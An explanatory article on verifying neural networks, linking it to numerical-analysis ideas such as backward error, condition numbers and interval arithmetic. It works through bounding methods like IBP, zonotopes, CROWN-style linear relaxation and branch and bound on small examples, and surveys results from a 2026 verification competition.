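# Verifying machine learning models: methods, limits and lessons from numerical analysis

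## What it means to verify a calculation and a learned model

Verifying a machine learning model means showing that it meets a precisely stated requirement. For example, the requirement might be that no change to an image below a given size alters the label a classifier gives it, or that a network steering a drone always brings it back to level flight. Engineers who simulate bridges, aircraft and ice sheets have verified their programs for decades, using methods that come largely from numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies how to compute approximate answers and how large their errors can be. Machine learning researchers more often test a trained model on examples they kept out of training and report the share it got right. Numerical analysts usually look for a limit on the error for each input, which this average doesn't provide.

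### Verification and validation

*What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives the definitions most simulation engineers accept. Verification establishes that a computational model accurately represents a mathematical model and its solution. Validation determines how faithfully the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) puts this more briefly: verification means solving the equations correctly, and validation means solving the correct equations. A program that computes the bending of a perfectly elastic beam correctly to ten digits passes verification, but it can still give the wrong answer for a bridge whose steel has cracked.

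ASME's 2025 *Introduction to VVUQ* (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification) divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks the program on a problem with a known answer, usually by confirming that the error shrinks at the predicted rate as the grid gets finer. Solution verification estimates the error of the run the engineer cares about, for which no exact answer is available.

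Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" a little differently. In *The difference between verification and validation*, Steve Easterbrook (2010) reprints the definitions he wrote down for NASA in the 1990s, in which verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. ASME warns that these systems-engineering concepts are distinct from its own. A software engineer compares a system with a written requirement, while a simulation engineer compares a number with the exact solution of an equation. People who verify neural networks follow the software engineers. The broad sense of verification, showing that a computation or model meets a stated requirement, therefore covers both fields, and solving the equations correctly is the special case that matters in scientific computing.

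"Validation" is more confusing, because in machine learning it commonly refers to a portion of the data. Developers fit a model's weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and keep a test set for the end. The European Union's AI Act adopts this usage. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and for tuning its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". By contrast, the NAFEMS leaflet advises hiding experimental results from modellers until they have finished their predictions, since people who can see the results tend to tune the model to them. An engineer would call a machine learning validation set calibration data, because its purpose is tuning. Jakeman and colleagues similarly note that cross-validation estimates accuracy on data resembling the training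 data but does not establish whether the model is fit for its purpose. Outside the phrase "validation set", "validation" is best kept for the engineers' meaning.

### Forward error, backward error and conditioning

Suppose a program returns 1.4142 as the square root of 2. How wrong is it?

One measure is the forward error, the distance between the computed answer and the exact one. The exact root begins 1.41421356, so the program is off by about 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, a relative error of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶. But calculating the forward error requires the exact answer, and anyone who had that would not need the program.

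Backward error can be calculated without knowing the true answer. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, defines it as the smallest change to the data for which the computed answer would be exactly right. If a program returns 1.4142 for √2, one multiplication shows that this is the exact square root of 1.99996164. The backward error is therefore about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ relative to the original value of 2.

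What connects the two errors is the condition number, which measures how much a problem magnifies small relative changes in its data. For a smooth function *f* of one number *x*, Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) has the formula

cond(*f*, *x*) = |*x f*′(*x*) / *f*(*x*)|.

For the square root this comes to exactly 1/2, whatever *x* is. The rule of thumb is then

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error,

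and here 1/2 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ gives the 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ found above, once the unrounded figures go in. The sign ≲ is a reminder that the rule drops terms of the order of the backward error squared, which matter only when the answer is already poor.

Taking a square root is well conditioned, but subtracting nearly equal numbers is the standard example of a badly conditioned problem. The textbook chapter *Problems and conditioning* uses 1.0000 − 1.0012 = −0.0012. The condition number with respect to the first number is 1.0000/0.0012, or about 830, so changing that number by one part in 100,000 changes the result by about 0.8 per cent. The subtraction loses three of the five digits, and a better algorithm could not prevent this, because the condition number depends only on the problem and the data. The algorithm does affect the backward error. If that error is no larger than the uncertainty already in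 the data, then, as Higham puts it, the result is as good as anyone can expect. James Wilkinson developed this approach in the 1950s and 1960s and had his greatest successes with it in linear algebra.

Numerical analysts also classify error bounds by when they can be derived. They derive an a priori bound before the computation, from known properties of the problem and the method, and an a posteriori bound afterward, from the computed answer. For example, squaring 1.4142 and comparing the result with 2 gives an a posteriori bound on its error as an approximation to √2.

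### Where errors come from

A real simulation has more that can go wrong than a square root. Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, split the gap between a simulated value and the true value in nature into four differences that add up to the whole:

(simulation − ideal computer) + (ideal computer − model) + (model − experiment) + (experiment − nature).

The "ideal computer" is a hypothetical machine with unlimited speed and memory, running the same program. The first difference is therefore due only to numerical approximation, and the second to faulty algorithms and programming mistakes. Verification covers both. The third is the error of the model, which validation assesses, and the fourth is the error of the measuring instruments. The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. A simulation that agrees closely with an experiment may contain a bug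 that offsets a bad physical assumption, which is a good reason to verify a program before using it to validate anything.

A learned component adds two kinds of error to those already in a simulation. Jakeman and colleagues use a running example, loosely based on work by He and colleagues, about the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Glaciologists have accurate equations for flowing ice but often solve a simplified version that takes less computation, and the difference between the two sets of equations is model-form error. Discretisation error arises because a computer cannot represent a continuous sheet of ice exactly, so the program divides it into finitely many pieces and assumes that thickness and velocity vary linearly across each one. Rounding error arises because every arithmetic operation keeps only so many digits. (The unit roundoff, *u*, is the largest relative error a single rounded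 operation can make, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision.) He and colleagues trained a neural network on runs of the simulation to predict the glacier's velocity from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The network can be wrong between those runs because there were only finitely many of them. The training procedure, a form of gradient descent, may also settle on weights that are worse than the best available ones, and on different weights each time it starts from a different random seed.

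Numerical analysts handle some of these errors much better than others. They routinely put rigorous bounds on rounding error. Programs that approach an answer by repeated improvement also have an iterative error, which remains because the program stops before fully converging, and engineers can usually track it. Discretisation error is harder to handle and is often the largest of the numerical errors. Engineers usually estimate it from solutions on successively finer grids. Roy, in *Verification*, describes how they multiply such an estimate by a safety factor to get a band around the answer. The band is a sensible precaution, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true value. Guarantees exist for some classes of equation. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges so that the result always contains the true value, can supply them, though it has drawbacks.

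Model-form error lies outside numerical analysis, and little can be learned about it without measurements of the real system. The remaining errors come from finite data and imperfect training. For simple fits, such as polynomials whose coefficients enter linearly, the optimisation error is zero apart from rounding. For neural networks, according to Jakeman and colleagues, convergence rates are generally unknown outside special classes of problem, there is no settled procedure for enlarging a network as the data grow, and the error often stops falling because training gets stuck. Solution verification of these models therefore currently consists of checking the trained model on separate test data, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient.

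### Networks and specifications

A trained network is in one respect a very tame object. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a feed-forward network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers **h**, multiplies it by a matrix of weights **A**, adds a list of constants **b**, and passes every entry *z* of the result through a fixed function. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, *z*), so that a layer computes

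**h**ₙₑₓₜ = max(0, **A** **h** + **b**),

with the last layer usually leaving out the max. There is nothing else in it. Once training is over the weights stay put, and the network is an explicit formula made of matrix products and a great many decisions about whether a number is positive.

Bollig gives two small example networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first computes the larger of its inputs exactly, because max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ always equals the larger of the two. The second has untidy weights of the kind training tends to produce. It returns values close to the maximum for three inputs: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (100, 0), however, it returns 107.9, because one of the hidden units has switched off and no longer supplies the correction it made at the other three points.

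To say what is wrong there, one needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The usual form, as in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is

for all *x*: *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)),

where *P* describes the inputs of interest and *Q* the acceptable outputs. Let *P* be "both inputs lie between 0 and 100" and *Q* be "the output is within 1 of the larger input". The second network violates this specification, and (100, 0) is a counterexample. Loosen the tolerance to 8 and the specification becomes true, since (100, 0) turns out to be the worst point in the whole square. No finite number of trial inputs could establish that by itself. Working through the formula does.

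A verifier is a program that settles such questions. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. A sound verifier will not certify the tolerance of 1, and a complete one will eventually certify the tolerance of 8. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that approves everything is complete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that an exact answer is possible for ReLU networks with piecewise-linear specifications, but that verifiers often relax the problem for speed and work with bounds that allow for the approximation. If those bounds are always conservative, the verifier stays sound but is no longer complete.

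Researchers in the field regard unsoundness as by far the worse fault. The annual contest for these programs awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### The known equation and the missing specification

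The example with the maximum was artificial in an important way, because the right answer was known. Forward error, backward error and condition number all refer to the exact function *f*. Numerical analysts can use them because they have *f* in writing, at least implicitly, as an equation to solve. Most learned models exist because nobody can write down the function wanted. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier. It is correct if it calls a dog a dog, but a formal proof would require us to state mathematically which arrays of pixels show dogs, and "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore."

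Even then, people can specify how a network's outputs should relate to one another. The most studied such property is local robustness, which requires every input within a given distance of a chosen one to receive the same label. In one of the competition's benchmarks, every colour value in a small photograph may shift by up to 1/255 of its range, and the verifier must show that no combination of these shifts changes the label. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a system for specifying and verifying learned models, notes that local robustness remains well defined where a full specification is impractical or impossible. Fairness can be specified in a similar way, for example by requiring that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same decision. These properties are worth having, but a useless model can have them too, since a classifier that labels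 every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

There are exceptions, and they take up a large part of the verification literature. Many of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concern the robustness of image classifiers, but proving that a network does its job, and not merely that it is steady, requires a setting where someone can specify the job. One such setting is aircraft collision avoidance, where the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, few enough for engineers to state in numbers which advice would be wrong in which situation. Another is surrogates, networks that stand in for a demanding computation. In a benchmark from electrical engineering, a network predicts the solution of a power-grid optimisation problem, and the verifier checks how badly the prediction can violate the power balance, the limits on the lines and generators, and the permitted voltages. The equations are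 all known, as they would be for a numerical analyst. Learned database indexes can also be specified, by limiting the prediction error over each interval of inputs.

Controllers are the third group, and one benchmark shows why validation is still needed after a proof. The task is to prove that a network flies a simplified quadrotor stably, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the craft settles. To make the problem simple enough for the verifiers, the benchmark's designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a second small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the imitation, and the verifier cannot check how closely the imitation matches a quadrotor.

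## Bounding a network's output over a whole set of inputs

A specification usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't run the network on each one. Most verifiers instead compute bounds that the output cannot cross for any input in the set. If the specification requires an output of at most 2.5 and the computed upper bound is 2.4, this proves that the network meets the specification. If the upper bound is 3, the result is inconclusive, because the true maximum could be above or below 2.5.

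A very small network is enough to compare the main methods:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with *x*₁ and *x*₂ between −1 and 1.

The largest value of *y* is 2. The function is convex, so its maximum over the square of inputs lies at a corner, and the four corners give 2, 2, 0 and 0. So *y* ≤ 2.5 is true, but not every method can prove it.

### Interval arithmetic

Ramon Moore set out interval arithmetic in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. Every quantity is a range, and every operation returns a range containing all the results that numbers from the original ranges could give:

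[*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

[*a*, *b*] × [*c*, *d*] = [min(*ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*), max(*ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*)]

Division works similarly if the divisor's range excludes zero. For a function that never decreases, such as the exponential or ReLU, evaluating the two endpoints of the input interval gives the bounds.

A computer has to round the ends of each range, and ordinary rounding could leave the exact answer outside it. To three digits, 1/3 rounds to 0.333, and the range [0.333, 0.333] does not contain 1/3. Interval programs therefore round lower ends down and upper ends up, which gives [0.333, 0.334]. Processors that follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round in both directions. This outward rounding guarantees that the final range contains the exact answer.

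The method's main weakness is that it ignores the connection between repeated occurrences of a variable. If *x* lies in [0, 1], *x* − *x* is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the ends of the ranges, so it gives the same result for *x* − *y*, where *y* is an unrelated variable with the same range. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. It disappears for continuous expressions in which each variable occurs only once, so rewriting a formula can help. Over [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for *x*² + *x*, but it gives the exact range, [−¼, 2], for the equivalent formula (*x* + ½)² − ¼. Narrower input ranges also help. Cutting [0, 1] in half shrinks the result for *x* − *x* to [−½, ½] on each half.

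### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is Moore's method applied to a network one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between **l** and **u**. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the limits after the layer's matrix multiplication as

**l**ₙₑₓₜ = **W**⁺**l** + **W**⁻**u** + **b**,

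**u**ₙₑₓₜ = **W**⁺**u** + **W**⁻**l** + **b**,

where **W**⁺ contains the positive weights and **W**⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A negative weight swaps the two limits, just as subtraction does. ReLU then acts on each limit separately. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ each lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns both ranges into [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4]. The upper bound is twice the true maximum and leaves *y* ≤ 2.5 unproved. It is loose because of the dependency problem, since both ReLUs could reach 2 only if *x*₂ were 1 and −1 at once. The possible pairs (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Even the tightest intervals allow every pair in the upright square around it, which has twice the area. The bound of 4 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2),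 which lies outside the diamond.

This loss, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect, compounds with depth. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the width of the bounds grows like ρᵏ over *k* layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the weight matrix with its negative entries made positive. Suppose a network applies the example's matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), 20 times without any ReLUs. Every two applications double the input, so the true output range is ±1,024, but the intervals double at every step and reach ±1,048,576.

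A numerical analyst facing this problem would try to rewrite the formula. That is seldom possible with a trained network, because every input to an ordinary layer feeds every unit, and training determines the signs of the weights. Developers can train a network so that its interval bounds stay tight, but this changes the network. The effect on accuracy is covered in the discussion of sensitivity.

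### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic, which João Comba and Jorge Stolfi described in 1993, addresses the dependency problem. It represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared symbols that each stand for an unknown number between −1 and 1. A number *x* in [0, 1] becomes ½ + ½ε, and *x* − *x* is exactly 0 because the ε terms cancel.

In the example the inputs are simply *x*₁ = ε₁ and *x*₂ = ε₂. The arguments of the ReLUs are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂, and these two expressions together describe the diamond exactly. ReLU isn't linear, so the method replaces it with a linear function and adds a new symbol to cover the error. For *z* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) exceeds *z*/2 by something between 0 and 1, which gives

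ReLU(*z*) = *z*/2 + ½ + ½η,

with η another unknown between −1 and 1. Adding the two ReLUs gives *y* = 1 + ε₁ + ½η₁ + ½η₂, so *y* lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3. The lower bound, however, is worse than the 0 that intervals found.

Specialists in network verification call a set of this form a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, which is the representation used in affine arithmetic. The two names have separate histories. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and their use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018. In his bibliography of affine arithmetic, Stolfi comments that *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*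 (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) "uses AA, that they call zonotope."

Between Moore's work and the work on neural networks, researchers spent a long time verifying ordinary software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s for computing a safe over-approximation of everything a program might do. Intervals are among its simplest tools. Astrée, an analyser built on this theory, checks aircraft control programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms. Urban and Miné also warn that some verification tools are sound only for idealised real numbers. These tools lack the protection of Moore's outward rounding, a problem discussed in the section on rounding error.

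Affine arithmetic loses part of its advantage on ReLU networks. For a smooth function, its error shrinks with the square of the width of the input range, while the error of plain interval arithmetic shrinks only in proportion to the width. ReLU has a kink at zero, so if a unit's input ranges over [−*h*, *h*], the linear approximation leaves an uncertainty of *h*/2, which is again only proportional to the width. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative adds no error. The tightness of the bounds therefore depends heavily on the number of unstable units, meaning those whose input ranges include zero.

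Zonotopes can also fail on long chains of computation. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a memory. It measured the size, or radius, of the largest change the bounds could certify as the distance *d* the change had to travel increased. For GRU and LSTM networks, two established designs, the median radius certified by intervals at *d* = 128 was at most a thousandth of that at *d* = 1. Zonotopes did better in principle but took 19 and 35 times as much computation, and at *d* = 1,024 they kept at least a tenth of the original radius on none of the GRU documents and 24% of the LSTM ones. The interval bounds did not collapse with Mamba, a newer design, because its update multiplies each component of the memory by its own nonnegative number, so an upright box stays an upright box and intervals lose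 little precision.

A star set is more flexible than a zonotope because it can also impose linear inequalities on its coefficients. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used star sets in *NNV3* to bound the effect of changing a network's weights. They let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2%, about the error from rounding them to 8 bits, and proved that 69 out of 100 images kept their label. An earlier method proved this for 13 images, and its bounds were too loose to tell whether the other 87 could change label.

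### Linear relaxation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known methods that enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*. If *u* ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if *l* ≥ 0 the output is always *z*, so neither case needs an approximation. If the range includes both signs, the upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the graph:

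ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

The lower line is α*z*, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The chord, the horizontal axis and the line through the origin with slope 1 enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph.

The method then works backwards from the output. In the example *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, so each ReLU is at most *z*/2 + 1. Substituting this for both gives

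*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This bound is tighter than the interval bound because *x*₂ cancels before any variable is replaced by its range. In a deeper network, the same substitution continues layer by layer until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, a ReLU with a positive coefficient is replaced by its upper line, and one with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to find.

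The choice of lower slope can make a large difference. Using the same slope α for both ReLUs gives

*y* ≥ α(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + α(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2α*x*₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0, while a slope of 1 gives −2. DeepPoly picks whichever of the two slopes leaves less area between the two lines, but here the areas are equal. A later method, α-CROWN, gives every unstable ReLU its own slope and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as networks are trained. Unlike in training, stopping early or getting stuck can't make the bound wrong, only looser, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

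Lower slopes also affect upper bounds wherever a negative weight follows a ReLU. If the plus sign between the two ReLUs is changed to a minus, the true maximum is still 2, and intervals now give exactly that. Linear relaxation also gives 2 when the slope α of the second ReLU's lower bound is at most ½, but for larger α it gives 1 + 2α, which reaches 3 at α = 1. A more elaborate method can therefore give a looser bound than intervals, so a careful verifier computes both and keeps the tighter one.

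For the original *y*, the results are:

| Method | Computed range of *y* | Is *y* ≤ 2.5 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | No |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | No |
| Linear relaxation, lower slopes 0 | 0 to 3 | No |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

### Proved limits

Could a better-chosen network make interval bounds sufficient? Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for some very simple tasks the answer is no. Place three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, and require a negative output at the outer two and a positive output in the middle. The midpoints between neighbours lie at −1 and 1, so an ideal classifier would keep the right sign everywhere within a distance of 1 from each point. The network

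*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = 1 − |*x*|

does exactly that. For inputs in [−*r*, *r*], however, interval arithmetic gives the output range [1 − 2*r*, 1], which is entirely positive only when *r* is below ½. Intervals therefore certify half of the true radius around the middle point.

Another network might allow a larger radius, but the theorem shows that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows intervals to certify every radius below 1. A classifier with the full radius must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there, so two different inputs share an output. By working through the operations from which any such network is built, Mirman and colleagues show that for some range strictly inside (−1, 1), the computed output range must then include 0, even though the true outputs are all positive.

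This is compatible with an earlier result, the interval universal approximation theorem, because that theorem allows a tolerance. Baader, Mirman and Vechev published it in 2020. It states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range to within the tolerance. For the three points, one network lets intervals certify a radius of 0.99 and another a radius of 0.999, but no network covers every radius short of 1. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time.

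They offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of test inputs both classified correctly and proved robust. It seems at best a partial explanation, because specifications in practice rarely require robustness all the way to the midpoint between two classes, and the theorem does not rule out certifying smaller radii. Their second result is stronger but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. If such a network must output exactly 1 or −1, in alternation, at ⌈2/*r*⌉ + 5 points spaced 2 apart, intervals cannot certify a radius *r* around all of them, however wide the layer is. For a radius of ½, this limit already applies with nine points.

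Linear relaxation also has a limit, which Salman and colleagues named the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, attribute it to bounding each ReLU separately. The triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of one ReLU, so no linear relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than all the triangles jointly allow. In the example this bound is 3. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, both ReLUs receive an input of 1, for which the triangle permits any output from 1 to 1.5. Two outputs of 1.5 satisfy every constraint and add up to 3, so no choice of slopes can bring the bound below 3.

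Getting past the barrier requires constraints that involve several ReLUs together. On the diamond of possible inputs (*z*₁, *z*₂), it is true that

ReLU(*z*₁) + ReLU(*z*₂) ≤ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 + 1.

Checking the four corners is enough to establish this, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The constraint gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum, and so proves *y* ≤ 2.5. Deriving such constraints takes a lot of computation when many ReLUs are involved, so Shmuel and Katz generate them for only a small subset of units. They choose these units using rules of thumb that verifiers already had for deciding which unit to split into cases. They added this method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on robustness questions about digit classifiers. Marabou solved 49% more of the questions than before and took 17% less time.

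Other methods also use the interactions between units. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, includes two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, that add linear constraints called cutting planes. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* adds zonotopes to an optimisation method that had previously treated each neuron independently. Splitting the problem into cases also overcomes the barrier, and most leading verifiers rely on it.

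### Reach in 2026

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much bounds can prove on their own. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic program that searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat understates what plain bounds can prove, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor (GPU) and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the cases that a basic CROWN-style calculation could settle, to make the contest harder.

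The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as some of the networks that verifiers have faced show:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From a single pixel to all of them |
| Image generator joined to a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of the five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 in every colour value |

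The largest network in the competition is nearly two thousand times the size of the transformers, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change. The image generators are also large, but only five input values vary. In the transformer benchmark, every colour value can change at once, and the network contains operations much harder to bound than ReLU. A transformer multiplies uncertain quantities together and passes the results through softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, note that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. More expressive sets can, but computing bounds from existing versions takes exponential time.

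The benchmark limits these transformers to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaces the usual normalisation step with a simpler one, so that they can be verified. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition's object detector is also a reduced version of a practical design, based on YOLOv2 but with a much smaller network at its core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its specification is modest too, requiring only that at least one predicted box still identify the object with sufficient confidence after any permitted change to the image.

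Strict proofs remain mostly out of reach for language models of a realistic size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to show that its choice of next token stays the same under any small change to its numerical input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because no false certificates turned up in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were false. The method is therefore not sound, because a factor tuned by testing gives no guarantee, as with engineers' safety factors for discretisation error. Duong, Le and Nguyen's ZonoGPT (2026) is another attempt to extend such set-based methods to large GPT models.

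Memory is also an obstacle, since the usual implementations keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. In one of two schemes they tried, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both the weights and the coefficients between two GPUs, which cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 units. This scheme can give looser bounds, because CROWN needs the range of every ReLU's input before it can draw its lines, and they computed some of these ranges by IBP to limit communication between the GPUs. They compared the results with single-GPU bounds on digit classifiers whose layers had 256 units, allowing each pixel to change by 0.02. For the smallest network the bounds agreed to within 10⁻⁷, but for the next size up they differed by as much as 5.6, and for the largest by as much as 792. All of these bounds were still sound, but a bound that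 is hundreds of units too wide rarely proves anything useful.

Their other approach divided only the stored weights and reassembled each layer when the calculation needed it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. The approach saved no memory once the verifier began splitting problems into cases, because the weights no longer took up most of the memory. A digit classifier, for example, had about 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes because the verifier stored a separate set for each of the thousands of cases it was working on at once.

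## Proving or refuting a property by splitting it into cases

Bounding each ReLU separately left *y* ≤ 2.5 unproved for the small network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), because the best such bound is 3. The bound is loose because the verifier doesn't know whether each ReLU's input is positive. It can get around this by trying both possibilities. Once the signs are fixed, *y* is a linear formula:

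| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *y* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 2, which proves *y* ≤ 2.5. But the number of cases doubles with each additional ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them many at a time.

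### Branch and bound

Branch and bound does this by first computing a bound for the whole problem, splitting the problem only if the bound is inconclusive, and then treating each part the same way. In the example, suppose the verifier splits on the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so even interval arithmetic settles that half. If the sum is positive, linear relaxation still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂, for a total of three cases instead of four. The reduction is far greater in larger networks, because settling a case early avoids all the cases it would otherwise be split into, and fixing one sign often tightens the bounds enough to fix others.

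The search ends when the verifier finds a counterexample or has settled every case. It must end because there are finitely many sign patterns, and once all the signs are fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can handle it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, at least in exact arithmetic. Most modern verifiers use it, according to Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*.

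Elsaleh and colleagues contribute a way to reuse results from earlier searches. When the verifier shows that a combination of signs is impossible or harmless, it records that combination as a "conflict". The conflict remains valid for any later question about the same network that allows only a subset of the original inputs and forbids only a subset of the original outputs. This helps, for example, in finding the largest safe change to an image, which takes a series of questions about different radii. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

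A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the range of *x*₂ into strips of width *w*, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on *y* of at most 2 + *w* on each strip. Four strips of width ½ are enough to prove *y* ≤ 2.5. Proving *y* ≤ 2.01 takes 200 strips, and no finite number is enough to prove *y* ≤ 2, although splitting on signs proves it with three cases. The number of inputs matters even more, because halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph gives 2³⁰⁷². Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs when there are only a few and ReLUs otherwise. PyRAT, one of the leading tools, chooses roughly this way.

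### The same idea in global optimisation

Since the 1970s, numerical analysts have combined interval arithmetic with branch and bound to find a function's global minimum or maximum with a guarantee. The program covers the region with boxes, bounds the function over each one, and discards any box that cannot contain a better value than the best found so far. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats. Verifying a network by splitting its inputs uses nearly the same algorithm. Verification is easier because the program can discard a box as soon as the bound meets the specification, without locating the optimum.

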